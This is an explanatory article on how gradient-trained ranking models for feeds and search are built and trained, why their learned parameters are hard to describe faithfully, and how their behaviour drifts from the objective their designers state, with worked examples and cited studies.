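# Explaining ranking models trained by gradient descent: why they are opaque and what can be truthfully documented

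## How a ranking model is built and trained

A ranking model scores each item in a set, and a service uses the scores to order the items for a user or a search query. Social media feeds, web search, shopping sites and music apps all work this way. The items the model scores are called candidates. An earlier stage that uses less computation selects them from a much larger collection, because scoring the whole collection with the ranking model would take too long.

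Engineers once wrote the scoring rule themselves. Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes EdgeRank, the formula Facebook used around 2010. It combined a hand-written measure of how much a user wanted to see a given poster, a number for the type of post (photos counted for more than text) and the age of the post. An engineer could explain why one post ranked above another by calculating their scores. Machine learning soon replaced EdgeRank. People still write parts of a modern ranking system, but a training procedure sets the numbers that largely determine the ranking. The system uses both the written and the trained parts on every request.

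### One request, from the app to the feed

Two Meta documents describe what happens when a user opens Explore, the Instagram page where people go to discover something new: *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), a post for engineers, and *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public system card that Meta updated in June 2026.

In the first stage, retrieval, several "sources" each select a few hundred items from the billions of photos and videos available. Some sources are written rules, such as "take what is trending". Others are learned, and the most important of these is a two-tower model, which is a pair of neural networks. One network takes in features of the user, and the other takes in features of an item. A feature is one piece of input information about the user, the item or the context, such as how many accounts the user follows, how long a video is, or what device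 the request comes from. Each network turns its features into an embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents the user or the item. Training arranges the embeddings so that a user's embedding is close to those of items the user is likely to engage with. The system then retrieves the items whose embeddings are nearest to the user's.

Instagram can compute the item embeddings in advance because they do not depend on the user. The drawback is that neither network can use features of the user-item pair, such as how long the user has spent on the author's posts, and Meta notes that such features are usually the most powerful.

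Retrieval returns at most 1,500 candidates. A light ranking model, again with two towers, cuts them to 100. It is trained to predict which candidates the next, heavier model would place near the top, so it learns from users' behaviour only indirectly, through that model.

The heavy model then scores the remaining 100, now also using the features of the pair. It has many outputs, called heads. One head gives the probability that the user will like the post, another that she will save it, and another that she will tap "Not Interested". The system card lists about three dozen such predictions (a few appear twice), each with a handful of input signals. Google's Discover feed uses fewer. *Heterogeneous Ranking in Industrial-Scale Recommender Systems* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a production model with 11 heads that cover both welcome actions and dismissals.

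After the model scores posts, written rules adjust the ranking. On Explore, these rules may prevent the same author from appearing twice in a row, and they remove or lower posts with bad "integrity" scores. Other platforms also filter before scoring, as X (2026) does with posts by blocked authors. Platforms also add advertisements and content they want to promote after scoring. A Knight First Amendment Institute paper that proposes labels for feeds, called "Feed Cards", cites leaked TikTok documents on "heating". Staff boost chosen videos until they reach a set number of views, so a ranking model's score doesn't explain why those videos are shown.

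Written rules and learned components overlap more than this walk-through suggests. People may write a rule to remove posts above a certain hate-speech score, but the score usually comes from a trained classifier. There is also rarely a single system to describe. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) explains that Instagram runs separate funnels for many surfaces, including those that determine which comments appear first and which notifications count as important.

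### The score, and two things called "weights"

One step is still missing. The heavy model produces a row of probabilities for each candidate, and a feed needs a single number to sort by. The usual answer is a weighted sum over actions:

$$\text{score}(u, i) = \sum_a w_a \cdot P(a \mid u, i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, $a$ is an action such as a like or a save, and $P(a \mid u, i)$ is the head's predicted probability of that action. The multipliers $w_a$ are the scoring weights, which are negative for unwelcome actions. Meta calls its version a "value model" and describes it as an approximation of a post's value to a user.

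The probabilities come from the learned parameters, the numbers inside the network that training sets. These are easy to confuse with the scoring weights, partly because engineers call both "weights", so a company that announces it has published its weights could mean either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post A has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a "see less", while post B has a 6 percent chance of a like and practically no chance of a "see less". With scoring weights of 1 for a like and −10 for a "see less", A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.06, so B goes first. If someone changes the −10 to −5, A's score rises to 0.075 and A goes first, although the model's predicted probabilities for both posts are the same as before.

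There are also far more learned parameters than adjustable settings. Meta counts hundreds of settings in Explore, including the scoring weights and the number of items to fetch from each source. In 2023 Twitter described a ranking network with about 48 million learned parameters, and Meta (2026) describes an advertising system designed to scale to around a trillion.

Teams often use an optimisation program to search for good scoring weights. The program tries out values on live traffic, sometimes for more than a month. People still choose the metric it should raise and the metrics it must not harm. The result is still a short list of numbers, each attached to a named action, and anyone with access can read it.

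The cascade of separate stages may not last. *TGR* (2026), from Tencent, describes it as the industry's long-standing design and proposes replacing parts of it with models that generate recommendations directly. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports a live experiment at Yandex Music in which a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, the pre-ranker and the final ranker, and the number of active users rose by 1.41 percent. However, *UniPinRec* (2026), from Pinterest, cites findings that generating candidates is not clearly better than looking them up by embedding. The Yandex model still has one head per task and still orders items by a fixed weighted sum of the heads, which matters for explaining its rankings.

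### One step of gradient descent

Before training, the learned parameters hold arbitrary values, so the model's scores are meaningless. Training requires a record of what users did and a loss, a formula that gives a large number when the model's output disagrees with the record and a small one when it agrees. Gradient descent calculates how much a slight increase in each learned parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps on more data.

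RankNet, a method from Microsoft, has a loss simple enough to work by hand. The account here follows Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, with his one shape constant set to 1. The training data are pairs of items in which one, $i$, ought to stand above the other, $j$. In web search a human judge may have graded the pages. In a feed, $i$ might be a post that the user tapped and $j$ one that she scrolled past in the same session, which is roughly how Bai and colleagues build pairs for Discover. The model gives the items scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, and RankNet converts the difference into a probability:

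$$P(i \text{ above } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The loss is $-\log P$. Suppose the model currently scores the pair in the wrong order, with $s_i = 1.0$ and $s_j = 1.5$. Then $P = 1/(1 + e^{0.5}) = 0.378$ and the loss is 0.974. The derivative of the loss with respect to $s_i$ is $P - 1 = -0.622$, so raising $s_i$ would reduce the loss. The derivative with respect to $s_j$ is +0.622, so lowering $s_j$ would also reduce it.

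The size of the push on each score depends on how wrong the model is. The derivative approaches −1 when a pair is in the wrong order by a wide margin, and 0 when it is in the right order by a wide margin. When two items are tied, their scores still get pushes of 0.5 in opposite directions.

But nobody can adjust a score directly. Only the learned parameters can change, and the chain rule passes the push down to them. For a parameter $\theta$ and a small step size $\eta$:

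$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \theta} \right)$$

A toy model has two learned parameters. The first, at 0.5, multiplies the number of times the user has liked the author's posts. The second, at 1.0, multiplies the post's views in millions. Item $i$ has no views yet and comes from an author whose posts the user has liked twice, so it scores 1.0. Item $j$ has 1.5 million views and comes from an author whose posts the user has never liked, so it scores 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the first parameter to 0.624 and lowers the second to 0.907. The scores become 1.249 and 1.360, so item $j$ is still ahead but by less, $P$ rises to 0.472, and the loss falls to 0.750.

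Training consists of repeating this step, though real steps are far smaller (Burges typically used step sizes between 0.001 and 0.00001). The value 0.624 resulted from one user's tap, the other numbers in the model at that moment and the step size, and no engineer chose it. On Explore, training continues after launch, since Meta built the networks so that it can retrain them every hour on fresh data.

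### Other losses

RankNet is a pairwise loss that depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change the loss. This is harmless when sorting by a single output, but it is a problem for the weighted sum above, which multiplies each head's output by a scoring weight. For that sum, a predicted 3 percent has to mean that the event happens about 3 times in 100.

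A pointwise loss supplies this. It is computed for one item at a time, as $-\log p$ if the action happened and $-\log(1 - p)$ if it did not, which ties $p$ to actual frequencies but ignores order. A listwise loss is computed over all the candidates together. Its common softmax form divides $e^{s_i}$ for the preferred item by the sum of $e^{s}$ over all candidates, then takes minus the logarithm of the result. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) argues that listwise losses fit the measures of ranking quality better, and that pairwise ones can converge slowly and depend heavily on which unclicked items the trainers sample. In practice, companies mix these losses. Discover's loss combines pointwise and RankNet terms, *OneRank* (2026) adds a listwise term to a pointwise one, and *Hierarchical Group-wise Ranking Framework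 for Recommendation Models* (2025) credits Twitter with pioneering such combinations.

Gradient descent cannot train a model directly on the standard measures of ranking quality. NDCG, for example, rewards lists that have the most relevant items near the top, and its value changes only when items swap places. A small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent has nothing to follow. LambdaRank, the successor to RankNet, instead multiplies the gradient from each pair of items by the amount NDCG would change if the two swapped places. The training objective, meaning the loss and the labels it uses, is therefore only an indirect version of the goal engineers would name if asked. Click labels widen the gap, because a click is a proxy for something nobody recorded, such as whether the item was relevant.

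### Faithful and plausible accounts

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it, and faithful if it matches how the system produced its output. Suppose the service built on the toy model tells its user why item $j$ came first. "Because many people have watched it" is faithful, since the entire score of 1.360 comes from the view count. She may well also accept "Because you like this author", since people expect reasons of that kind, even though she has never liked anything by this author. Careful reading is enough to judge whether an explanation is plausible, but judging whether it is faithful takes access to the model or an experiment on it. This check is trivial for the toy model because it has only two learned parameters.

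An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless to the person who asked for it. Users want to know why they see a particular post and how to see fewer like it. Engineers are more likely to ask what changed inside the model after the latest retraining. Bai and colleagues built a monitoring tool for Discover that tracks which parts of the network handle which kinds of content across versions. Outside researchers care about effects over many users, such as whether a feed gives angry posts more reach than they would otherwise get, and they seldom have access to the model. Regulators need to establish whether a company runs the system it described and what a proposed rule would change.

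Narayanan writes that platform companies discuss their ranking methods quite openly at engineering conferences, but that the details that matter to engineers differ subtly from those that matter to users and society. He knew of only two published studies by major platforms on the effects of their algorithms.

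## Why learned parameters resist description

The kind of openness Narayanan found at engineering conferences addresses only part of the problem. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state hides how its system works. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is a mismatch of scale between a model that adjusts a huge number of quantities at once and the way people reason. Burrell uses "opacity" as an umbrella term for many difficulties, but Beisbart (2026) points out that it can also name one specific problem. A trained engineer with full access to the model would face only the mismatch of scale, which has several separate causes in ranking models.

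### One concept, many numbers

Each of the toy model's two learned parameters multiplied one named feature, so anyone could say what it was for. The learned numbers in an embedding aren't tied to named features in this way. Matrix factorisation, the simplest kind of recommender that uses embeddings, scores a user and an item by the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For example, a user with the embedding (1, 1) and an item with the embedding (2, 1) get a score of 1×2 + 1×1 = 3.

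Suppose the user taps this item and a training step raises the score. The derivative of the score with respect to each of the user's numbers is the item's corresponding number, which is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The step therefore raises both of the user's numbers, the first by twice as much as the second. It also changes both of the item's numbers, which changes the item's score for every other user. All four numbers now combine the effects of this tap with those of every earlier tap. Real embeddings are much longer, and a neural network passes them through further layers where the same thing happens. The result is usually called a distributed representation, in which information about one concept, such as a taste for cooking videos, is spread across many numbers.

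One number also helps represent many concepts, which is unavoidable when a model stores more concepts than it has numbers. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two numbers. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three point in evenly spaced directions. The dot product of a stored colour with the direction being tested is 1 if they match and −0.5 otherwise. The model can therefore tell the three colours apart, but neither number represents only one colour.

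If an object is red, green and blue at once, and the model adds the three lists together, the result is (0, 0), the same as for an object with no colour. This kind of storage, called superposition, therefore works well only if few of the concepts occur together. Word embeddings show the same mixing. For example, the embedding of "tie" combines directions for clothing and for sports results.

A unit can respond to several concepts even when the model has room to represent each one separately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a model may give every concept its own direction, at right angles to all the others, without those directions lining up with the units. Most of the direct evidence comes from language and vision models. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the study of recommenders as relatively unexplored, and adds that meaning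 in a recommender arises from the interaction of user and item embeddings, so examining only one of them can mislead. Researchers try to separate the concepts with sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a few active units.

### Different numbers, same ranking

Training doesn't push concepts to line up with single numbers, because the loss depends only on the scores, and many sets of numbers give the same scores. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out what this means for a common way of describing a recommender, which is to measure how alike two items are by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.9 between two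 films does not by itself show that the model treats them as similar.

For the same user (1, 1), the items (2, 1) and (1, −1) score 3 and 0, and the cosine between them is 0.32. If we divide the first number of each item by 4 and multiply the user's first number by 4, the scores stay the same because the two changes cancel in the dot product, but the cosine falls to −0.76. With the opposite scaling, the cosine is 0.93.

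| Version | User | First item | Second item | Scores | Cosine between items | Sum of all squared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 0 | 0.32 | 9.0 |
| Items' first number ÷ 4 | (4, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.25, −1) | 3 and 0 | −0.76 | 19.3 |
| Items' first number × 4 | (0.25, 1) | (8, 1) | (4, −1) | 3 and 0 | 0.93 | 83.1 |

All three versions rank the items identically, but someone reading the embeddings would conclude that the items are slightly alike, nearly opposite, or almost the same, depending on the version.

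Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the regulariser, a term that engineers add to the loss to discourage the model from fitting noise. In the notation of Steck and colleagues, $X$ records which users consumed which items, $XA$ holds the user embeddings and $B$ holds the item embeddings. They compare two common regularisers:

$$\lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda \left( \lVert XA \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2 \right)$$

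The first regulariser penalises the product of the two matrices. Rescaling by a diagonal matrix $D$ replaces $A$ with $AD$ and $B^\top$ with $D^{-1}B^\top$, which leaves the product unchanged, so this regulariser does not remove the freedom to rescale. The second removes it by penalising the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately. The three versions in the table have different sums of squares, and the second regulariser would penalise the original least.

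The second regulariser gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues cite experiments in which the first gave more accurate predictions on held-out data, and they leave open whether the unique cosines measure similarity well. The first can give bizarre results. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as the catalogue has items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly 0. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, the choice among reasonable scalings greatly changed which items appeared to belong together.

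Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training forces every item embedding to have length 1, an arbitrary rescaling would break that constraint. His proof skips the case where stretching one coordinate and shrinking another cancel out for every item, but a large and varied catalogue would rule that out. He accepts that the problem is real for ordinary matrix factorisation and for two-tower models without the constraint, and that adjusting the lengths after training doesn't help.

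Both remedies still allow the embeddings to be rotated. Rotating all the embeddings in the original version clockwise by 45 degrees changes the user to (1.41, 0) and the items to (2.12, −0.71) and (0, −1.41). The scores and the cosine stay the same, but the user's second number drops from 1 to 0. So even if training settles how similar two items are, it gives no fixed basis for a claim such as "the second number measures interest in comedy". Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because different layers may have different regularisers. Swapping two units in a layer of a deep network, along with all their connections, also leaves every output unchanged.

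### Equally accurate models that disagree

Rescaling and rotation change a model's internals without changing its outputs, so a description of the outputs would still be accurate. But two training runs can also produce models that give different outputs while doing equally well on every test the engineers run.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data. They varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting values and other chance elements of a training run, and tested the resulting models on inputs that differed from the training data in planned ways. Models that had performed about equally well on held-out data performed differently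 on these inputs.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. An accurate skin-cancer classifier may rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, and any equally accurate model trained on the same photographs would probably rely on them too. With underspecification, models vary between training runs, so examining the model from one run doesn't reveal what the next will do.

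Their case studies came from medicine, vision and language. For ranking, the most detailed evidence is from Google, where Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, compared duplicate models from production systems. Such duplicates can have the same average loss and still differ on individual predictions. Shamir and Lin measured the difference for each example as

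$$\frac{2\,\lvert \hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2 \rvert}{\hat{y}_1 + \hat{y}_2}$$

where $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ are the two models' predicted probabilities, and then took the average. It was 17 percent in one system and 20 percent in another.

Differences of this size can change the order of a feed. In the earlier example, post A scored 0.05, just behind post B at 0.06. If a second training run put A's chance of a like at 11.9 percent instead of 10, a difference of 17 percent by this formula, A would score 0.069 and rank ahead of B.

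According to Shamir and Lin, these differences don't shrink with more data, and starting every run from the same values doesn't remove them. Production training runs on many machines in parallel, so the order of updates varies, and small early deviations can lead to different end points. The size of the differences depends partly on how engineers design the network. Replacing a sharp-cornered function inside it with a smooth one cut the 17 percent to 7.5 percent and the 20 percent to 10 percent.

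Recent evidence from recommenders is thinner and less direct. *User-Adaptive Fusion of Multiple Foundation Models for Recommender Systems* (2026) compares the sets of users who benefit from a model across random seeds. The average overlap between sets, measured as shared users divided by all users in either set, is about 0.8. For two sets of equal size, that means about 11% of the users who benefited from one run did not benefit from the other. This overlap does not measure how many recommended items changed.

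The result is starker in drug discovery. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) ranks 468 molecules against 469 proteins with models that differ only in their seed. Two models' top-10 lists of molecules shared 2.2 entries on average. Chance would give about 0.2, so the models had learned something in common, but a chemist with time to test ten molecules would get a mostly different list from each. A feed has far more behavioural data to constrain it, so its lists may well agree more. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026), which studies models that predict missing facts in databases, finds that more accurate configurations are not reliably more stable. Varying one source of randomness also causes about as much instability as varying all of them, so controlling a single source achieves little.

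Equally accurate models don't always disagree much. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built many readable models of inmates' risk of reoffending and found that they agreed much more than in the theoretical worst case. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that two classifiers cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, so two models that are each wrong 2 percent of the time disagree on at most 4 percent of cases. This limit is of little use for predicting clicks, because whether a person taps a post is partly chance and even an excellent model makes many errors. The same paper shows that the disagreement cannot be calculated from accuracy alone, so a company has to train the model at least twice and compare the results.

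The disagreement carries over to explanations. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) takes the ten best models for each of 81 datasets and ranks the input features by importance in each model. In one dataset, one feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another, although all ten models were almost equally accurate. "This feature matters most" may therefore be a reasonable description of one trained model but not of the pipeline that produced it.

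### Descriptions that expire

Companies often retrain their models on new data. Instagram's Explore can retrain hourly, so a description of what its learned parameters mean could be out of date an hour after someone finishes it.

In the Netflix paper *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) compared embeddings of the same users from versions of a recommender two weeks apart. The average cosine similarity was 0.013, about what two unrelated directions would give. It rose to 0.82 after they transformed each version's embeddings into a common set of coordinates, using a method that leaves every score unchanged. Most of the apparent change had therefore come from arbitrary coordinates. The remaining gap could reflect new viewing habits, differences in the data or chance in training, and the test doesn't separate these. After four weeks, the aligned similarity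 had fallen to 0.75 for users but was still 0.82 for items.

Alignment therefore helps, and it adds only one matrix multiplication. Without it, even a correct label for a direction stops working after the next retraining. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) tests this on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. For each genre, it fits a classifier to one version's embeddings, in effect recording which direction corresponds to comedy or horror, and then applies the classifier to later versions. The labels carry over only if the developers align the versions or build compatibility into the training. *Cross-Day Compatibility of Daily Item Embeddings* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that produces new embeddings every day, where an item's embedding can change in both direction and length between versions. Alignment keeps the coordinates consistent, but someone still has to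 find out what they mean and check that the meaning hasn't changed over time.

Overall accuracy may survive retraining better than the coordinates do. In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) ask how far an evaluation can be trusted after the model is retrained. They used book reviews from Goodreads and relabelled half of the second year's books as new items to force a change. For each of three algorithms, they trained one model on the earlier data and another on both years. They then counted how often the top 20 included a held-out book that the user had rated five stars.

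On the first year's held-out books, the retrained models did about as well as the old ones, with one algorithm losing 1.1 percentage points and the other two gaining 0.8 and 3.8. On the second year's books, retraining raised the hit rate by 18 to 28 points. These are preliminary results from one dataset, and Lavoura and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained models had seen data from after the first test period. Individual users could also have received different lists even where the hit rate stayed steady.

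### What disclosure changes

If a company published its code and every learned parameter, the model would no longer be secret. Many people would still lack the technical literacy to understand it, though education or a trusted expert could help. The mismatch of scale would remain even for experts. Netflix's own engineers have full access and expertise, yet Zielnicki and Hsiao still call the dimensions of an embedding space "arbitrary and uninterpretable". Google's engineers could inspect both of their duplicate models, but they learned how far the models disagreed by comparing predictions.

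The learned parameters of any model, together with the code that runs them, are a complete and faithful description of it, because they determine every score. A ranking model can therefore be described in principle, but the description is very long. Reading out the 48 million learned parameters of Twitter's 2023 ranking network at one per second would take about 18 months without a break.

The full list of parameters has bigger problems than its length. Unlike a line in a telephone directory, a learned parameter has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on the other numbers around it. The list also contains details that have nothing to do with the ranking, as the three versions in the table show, and it describes only one training run, so retraining makes it out of date. Above all, a description is useful if it lets someone answer a question with less work than running the model.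 To find out from the list whether a feed favours angry posts, a researcher would have to run the model on many posts and look at the results.

A short description of a large model can be true if it covers less than the full list of parameters does. It might state how one version ranked a particular set of posts for a particular group of users, or how the scores moved when a tester changed one input. Such claims need a version number, a defined set of inputs and an experiment. Outsiders can run that experiment if the parameters are published and they can also get realistic inputs.

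## How learned behaviour departs from the stated objective

Companies usually describe a ranking model by stating its purpose in a sentence, rather than by listing what may be 48 million parameters. For example, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts that start conversations and "meaningful interactions between people".

A ranking system's behaviour can depart from its stated purpose at each of several steps, for a different reason each time. Engineers choose a recorded action to stand in for the purpose, and a loss to train on. Gradient descent then finds a function that fits past data. Finally, the company applies that function to new posts, and the resulting order affects what people do next.

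### From the purpose to the label

A social media company may want advertising revenue, satisfied users or a healthier public debate. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the company has no good way to measure how showing one post to one user affects any of these. But it can record what the user does with the post, so almost all social media platforms rank by engagement, which Narayanan defines as any score based only on users' moment-to-moment actions.

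An accurate record of what users do can still be a poor proxy. YouTube optimised for click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to watch time. Narayanan blames the earlier metric for the spread of clickbait thumbnails. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, but short videos are easier to finish. He suggests this may be why videos under 15 seconds still dominated the app after TikTok lifted its length limit.

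Clicks also depend on where an item appears, because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. Researchers call this position bias, and they often describe it with the examination model:

$$P(\text{click on } i \text{ at position } k) = P(\text{seen at } k) \times P(i \text{ is relevant})$$

*To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains that, in this model, a user who sees an item clicks on it if she judges it relevant. The propensity is the chance that she sees it. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) gives one formula for the propensity at rank $k$, $(1/k)^\eta$, where $\eta$ is the severity of the bias. With $\eta = 1$, users see the top result every time and the fourth result a quarter of the time.

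Here is an invented case with two search results, M and N, each shown 1,000 times:

| Result | Position | Chance of being seen | Chance of being relevant | Clicks | Multiplier per click | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| N | 4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 150 | 4 | 600 |

A model trained on the raw clicks would put M first, although N is relevant twice as often. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each click's term in the loss by the propensity. These weights apply to training examples and are separate from the scoring weights that combine a model's heads. Dividing the corrected clicks by 1,000 gives the true chances of relevance, 0.3 for M and 0.6 for N.

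*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) supplied the theory for this method and reported that it works well even when the clicks are noisy and the propensities are somewhat wrong. If the propensities are right, a model trained on corrected clicks should converge to the model that true relevance labels would have produced. Engineers can now turn on a position-bias correction with one setting in XGBoost, a machine-learning library, according to its documentation.

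The correction depends on propensities that nobody observes directly. If the engineers in the example had assumed $\eta = 0.5$, they would have multiplied N's clicks by 2 instead of 4, and the two results would have tied. Estimating propensities from old logs is hard because the previous ranking model tended to put relevant results at the top, so a high click rate in first place reflects both attention and relevance. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) proposes a statistical adjustment to separate the two.

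Real logs contain other distortions. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) lists how results look on the page, invalid clicks and malicious traffic, and suggests that these can distort propensities that a model learns from the data. One of its remedies is to use fixed multipliers, based on click rates, that rise from 1 in first place to 2.51 in tenth. The formula above with $\eta = 1$ would give 10 for tenth place, so the multiplier depends heavily on the method chosen. Large multipliers also increase the effect of accidental clicks. With $\eta = 1$, one mistaken tap in fiftieth place counts as much as 50 clicks in first place.

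Inverse propensity weighting cannot correct for items that the system never showed, because those items have no clicks. Even a perfect correction recovers only the chance that someone who sees an item will click on it. People who see a misleading thumbnail click on it because they want to know more, so it keeps its advantage after the correction.

### From the label to the loss

With perfect labels, engineers would still have to choose a loss, because gradient descent cannot optimise NDCG directly. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le) introduced LambdaRank to work around this problem.

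RankNet's pairwise loss has usable derivatives, but it can favour a different list from the one the stated objective favours. Suppose two of ten search results are relevant. If they are in first and tenth place, eight pairs are in the wrong order, because eight irrelevant results stand above the tenth. If they are in fourth and fifth place, only six pairs are wrong, so counting pairs favours this list even though its top three results are all irrelevant.

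NDCG favours the list with relevant results in first and tenth place, which scores 0.79, over the list with them in fourth and fifth, which scores 0.50. In this simple case, each relevant result in position $k$ contributes $1/\log_2(k+1)$, and NDCG is the total divided by that of the best possible order.

LambdaRank's multiplier for each pair is the change in NDCG from swapping its two items. Swapping the relevant result in tenth place with the irrelevant result in second place would change NDCG by 0.210, while swapping it with the irrelevant result in ninth place would change NDCG by only 0.007. The multiplier for the pair with second place is about 29 times larger, so training concentrates on errors near the top.

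With LambdaRank, engineers specify the gradients directly, without first writing down a loss. *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (2019) makes this point about LambdaMART, a later version built from decision trees, and calls its gradients heuristic. It also says that most ranking losses are only loosely related to measures like NDCG. LambdaMART nevertheless performs well. According to Burges, an ensemble of LambdaMART models won one track of a 2010 Yahoo ranking competition. Researchers later found a loss that accounts for LambdaRank's gradients. Even so, "trained to maximise NDCG" describes the engineers' aim better than it describes the calculation, so an accurate document would give the gradient rule.

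### From the loss to the learned function

A low loss means that a function fits the logs, but many functions may fit them equally well. The toy model from earlier has two learned parameters, which multiply the user's past likes for the author and the post's views in millions. In a log where these two features were always equal, a post by an author the user had liked twice would always have two million views.

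Each post in the log then gets the same score under the parameter pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so all three pairs have the same loss. They can still rank new posts differently. Suppose one new post has no views and comes from an author the user has liked twice, while another has two million views and comes from a stranger. The pair (1, 0) ranks the liked author's post first by 2 to 0, (0, 1) ranks the stranger's post first by 2 to 0, and (0.5, 0.5) gives a tie.

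Because the two features are equal in every example, each step of gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at whatever arbitrary value it had before training. Features in real logs are rarely identical, but many are closely related, which is one source of the underspecification described earlier. The purpose, the labels and the loss are the same for all three models, so documenting them would not reveal which model the company has.

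### From the function to the next round of data

Once a model is in use, its rankings help determine its next training data. In the search example, a model trained on raw clicks keeps M in first place, and M gets another 300 clicks while N gets another 150. The new log seems to confirm the ranking, although N got fewer clicks because it was ranked lower. Showing some results in random order would break this loop, but the users who saw those lists would get worse results.

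People also adapt to ranking models. Narayanan cites research finding that US politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes the same cycle in general terms, in which changes to the algorithm influence users' behaviour, which then influences the algorithm. What a model learns about people's tastes therefore partly reflects how they responded to earlier models. This makes it hard to say what a feed would look like without a ranking model, which is the comparison outside researchers need.

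### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one in February 2023. At about that time, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten types of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

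The researchers recruited 806 US users through an online survey platform and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of her ranked timeline and hid them from her. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts she followed. She then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

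The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological timelines, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers usually vary. Participants answered questions about partisanship and political groups only for tweets they had marked as political.

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
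| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of her opponents | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of her own side | – | +0.08 |
| Wish to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's system selected, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. A system can therefore raise measured engagement while choosing political posts that users say they don't want.

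Readers of the ranked timeline reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had predicted more happiness and less of the other three, reasoning that platforms keep the algorithms that bring users back.

Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences would not fully solve the problem. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each user by her stated preferences. The new top ten was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this imbalance. Stated preferences are another proxy label with their own side effects, and a pool of 20 tweets is too small to show how ranking by them would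 work at full scale.

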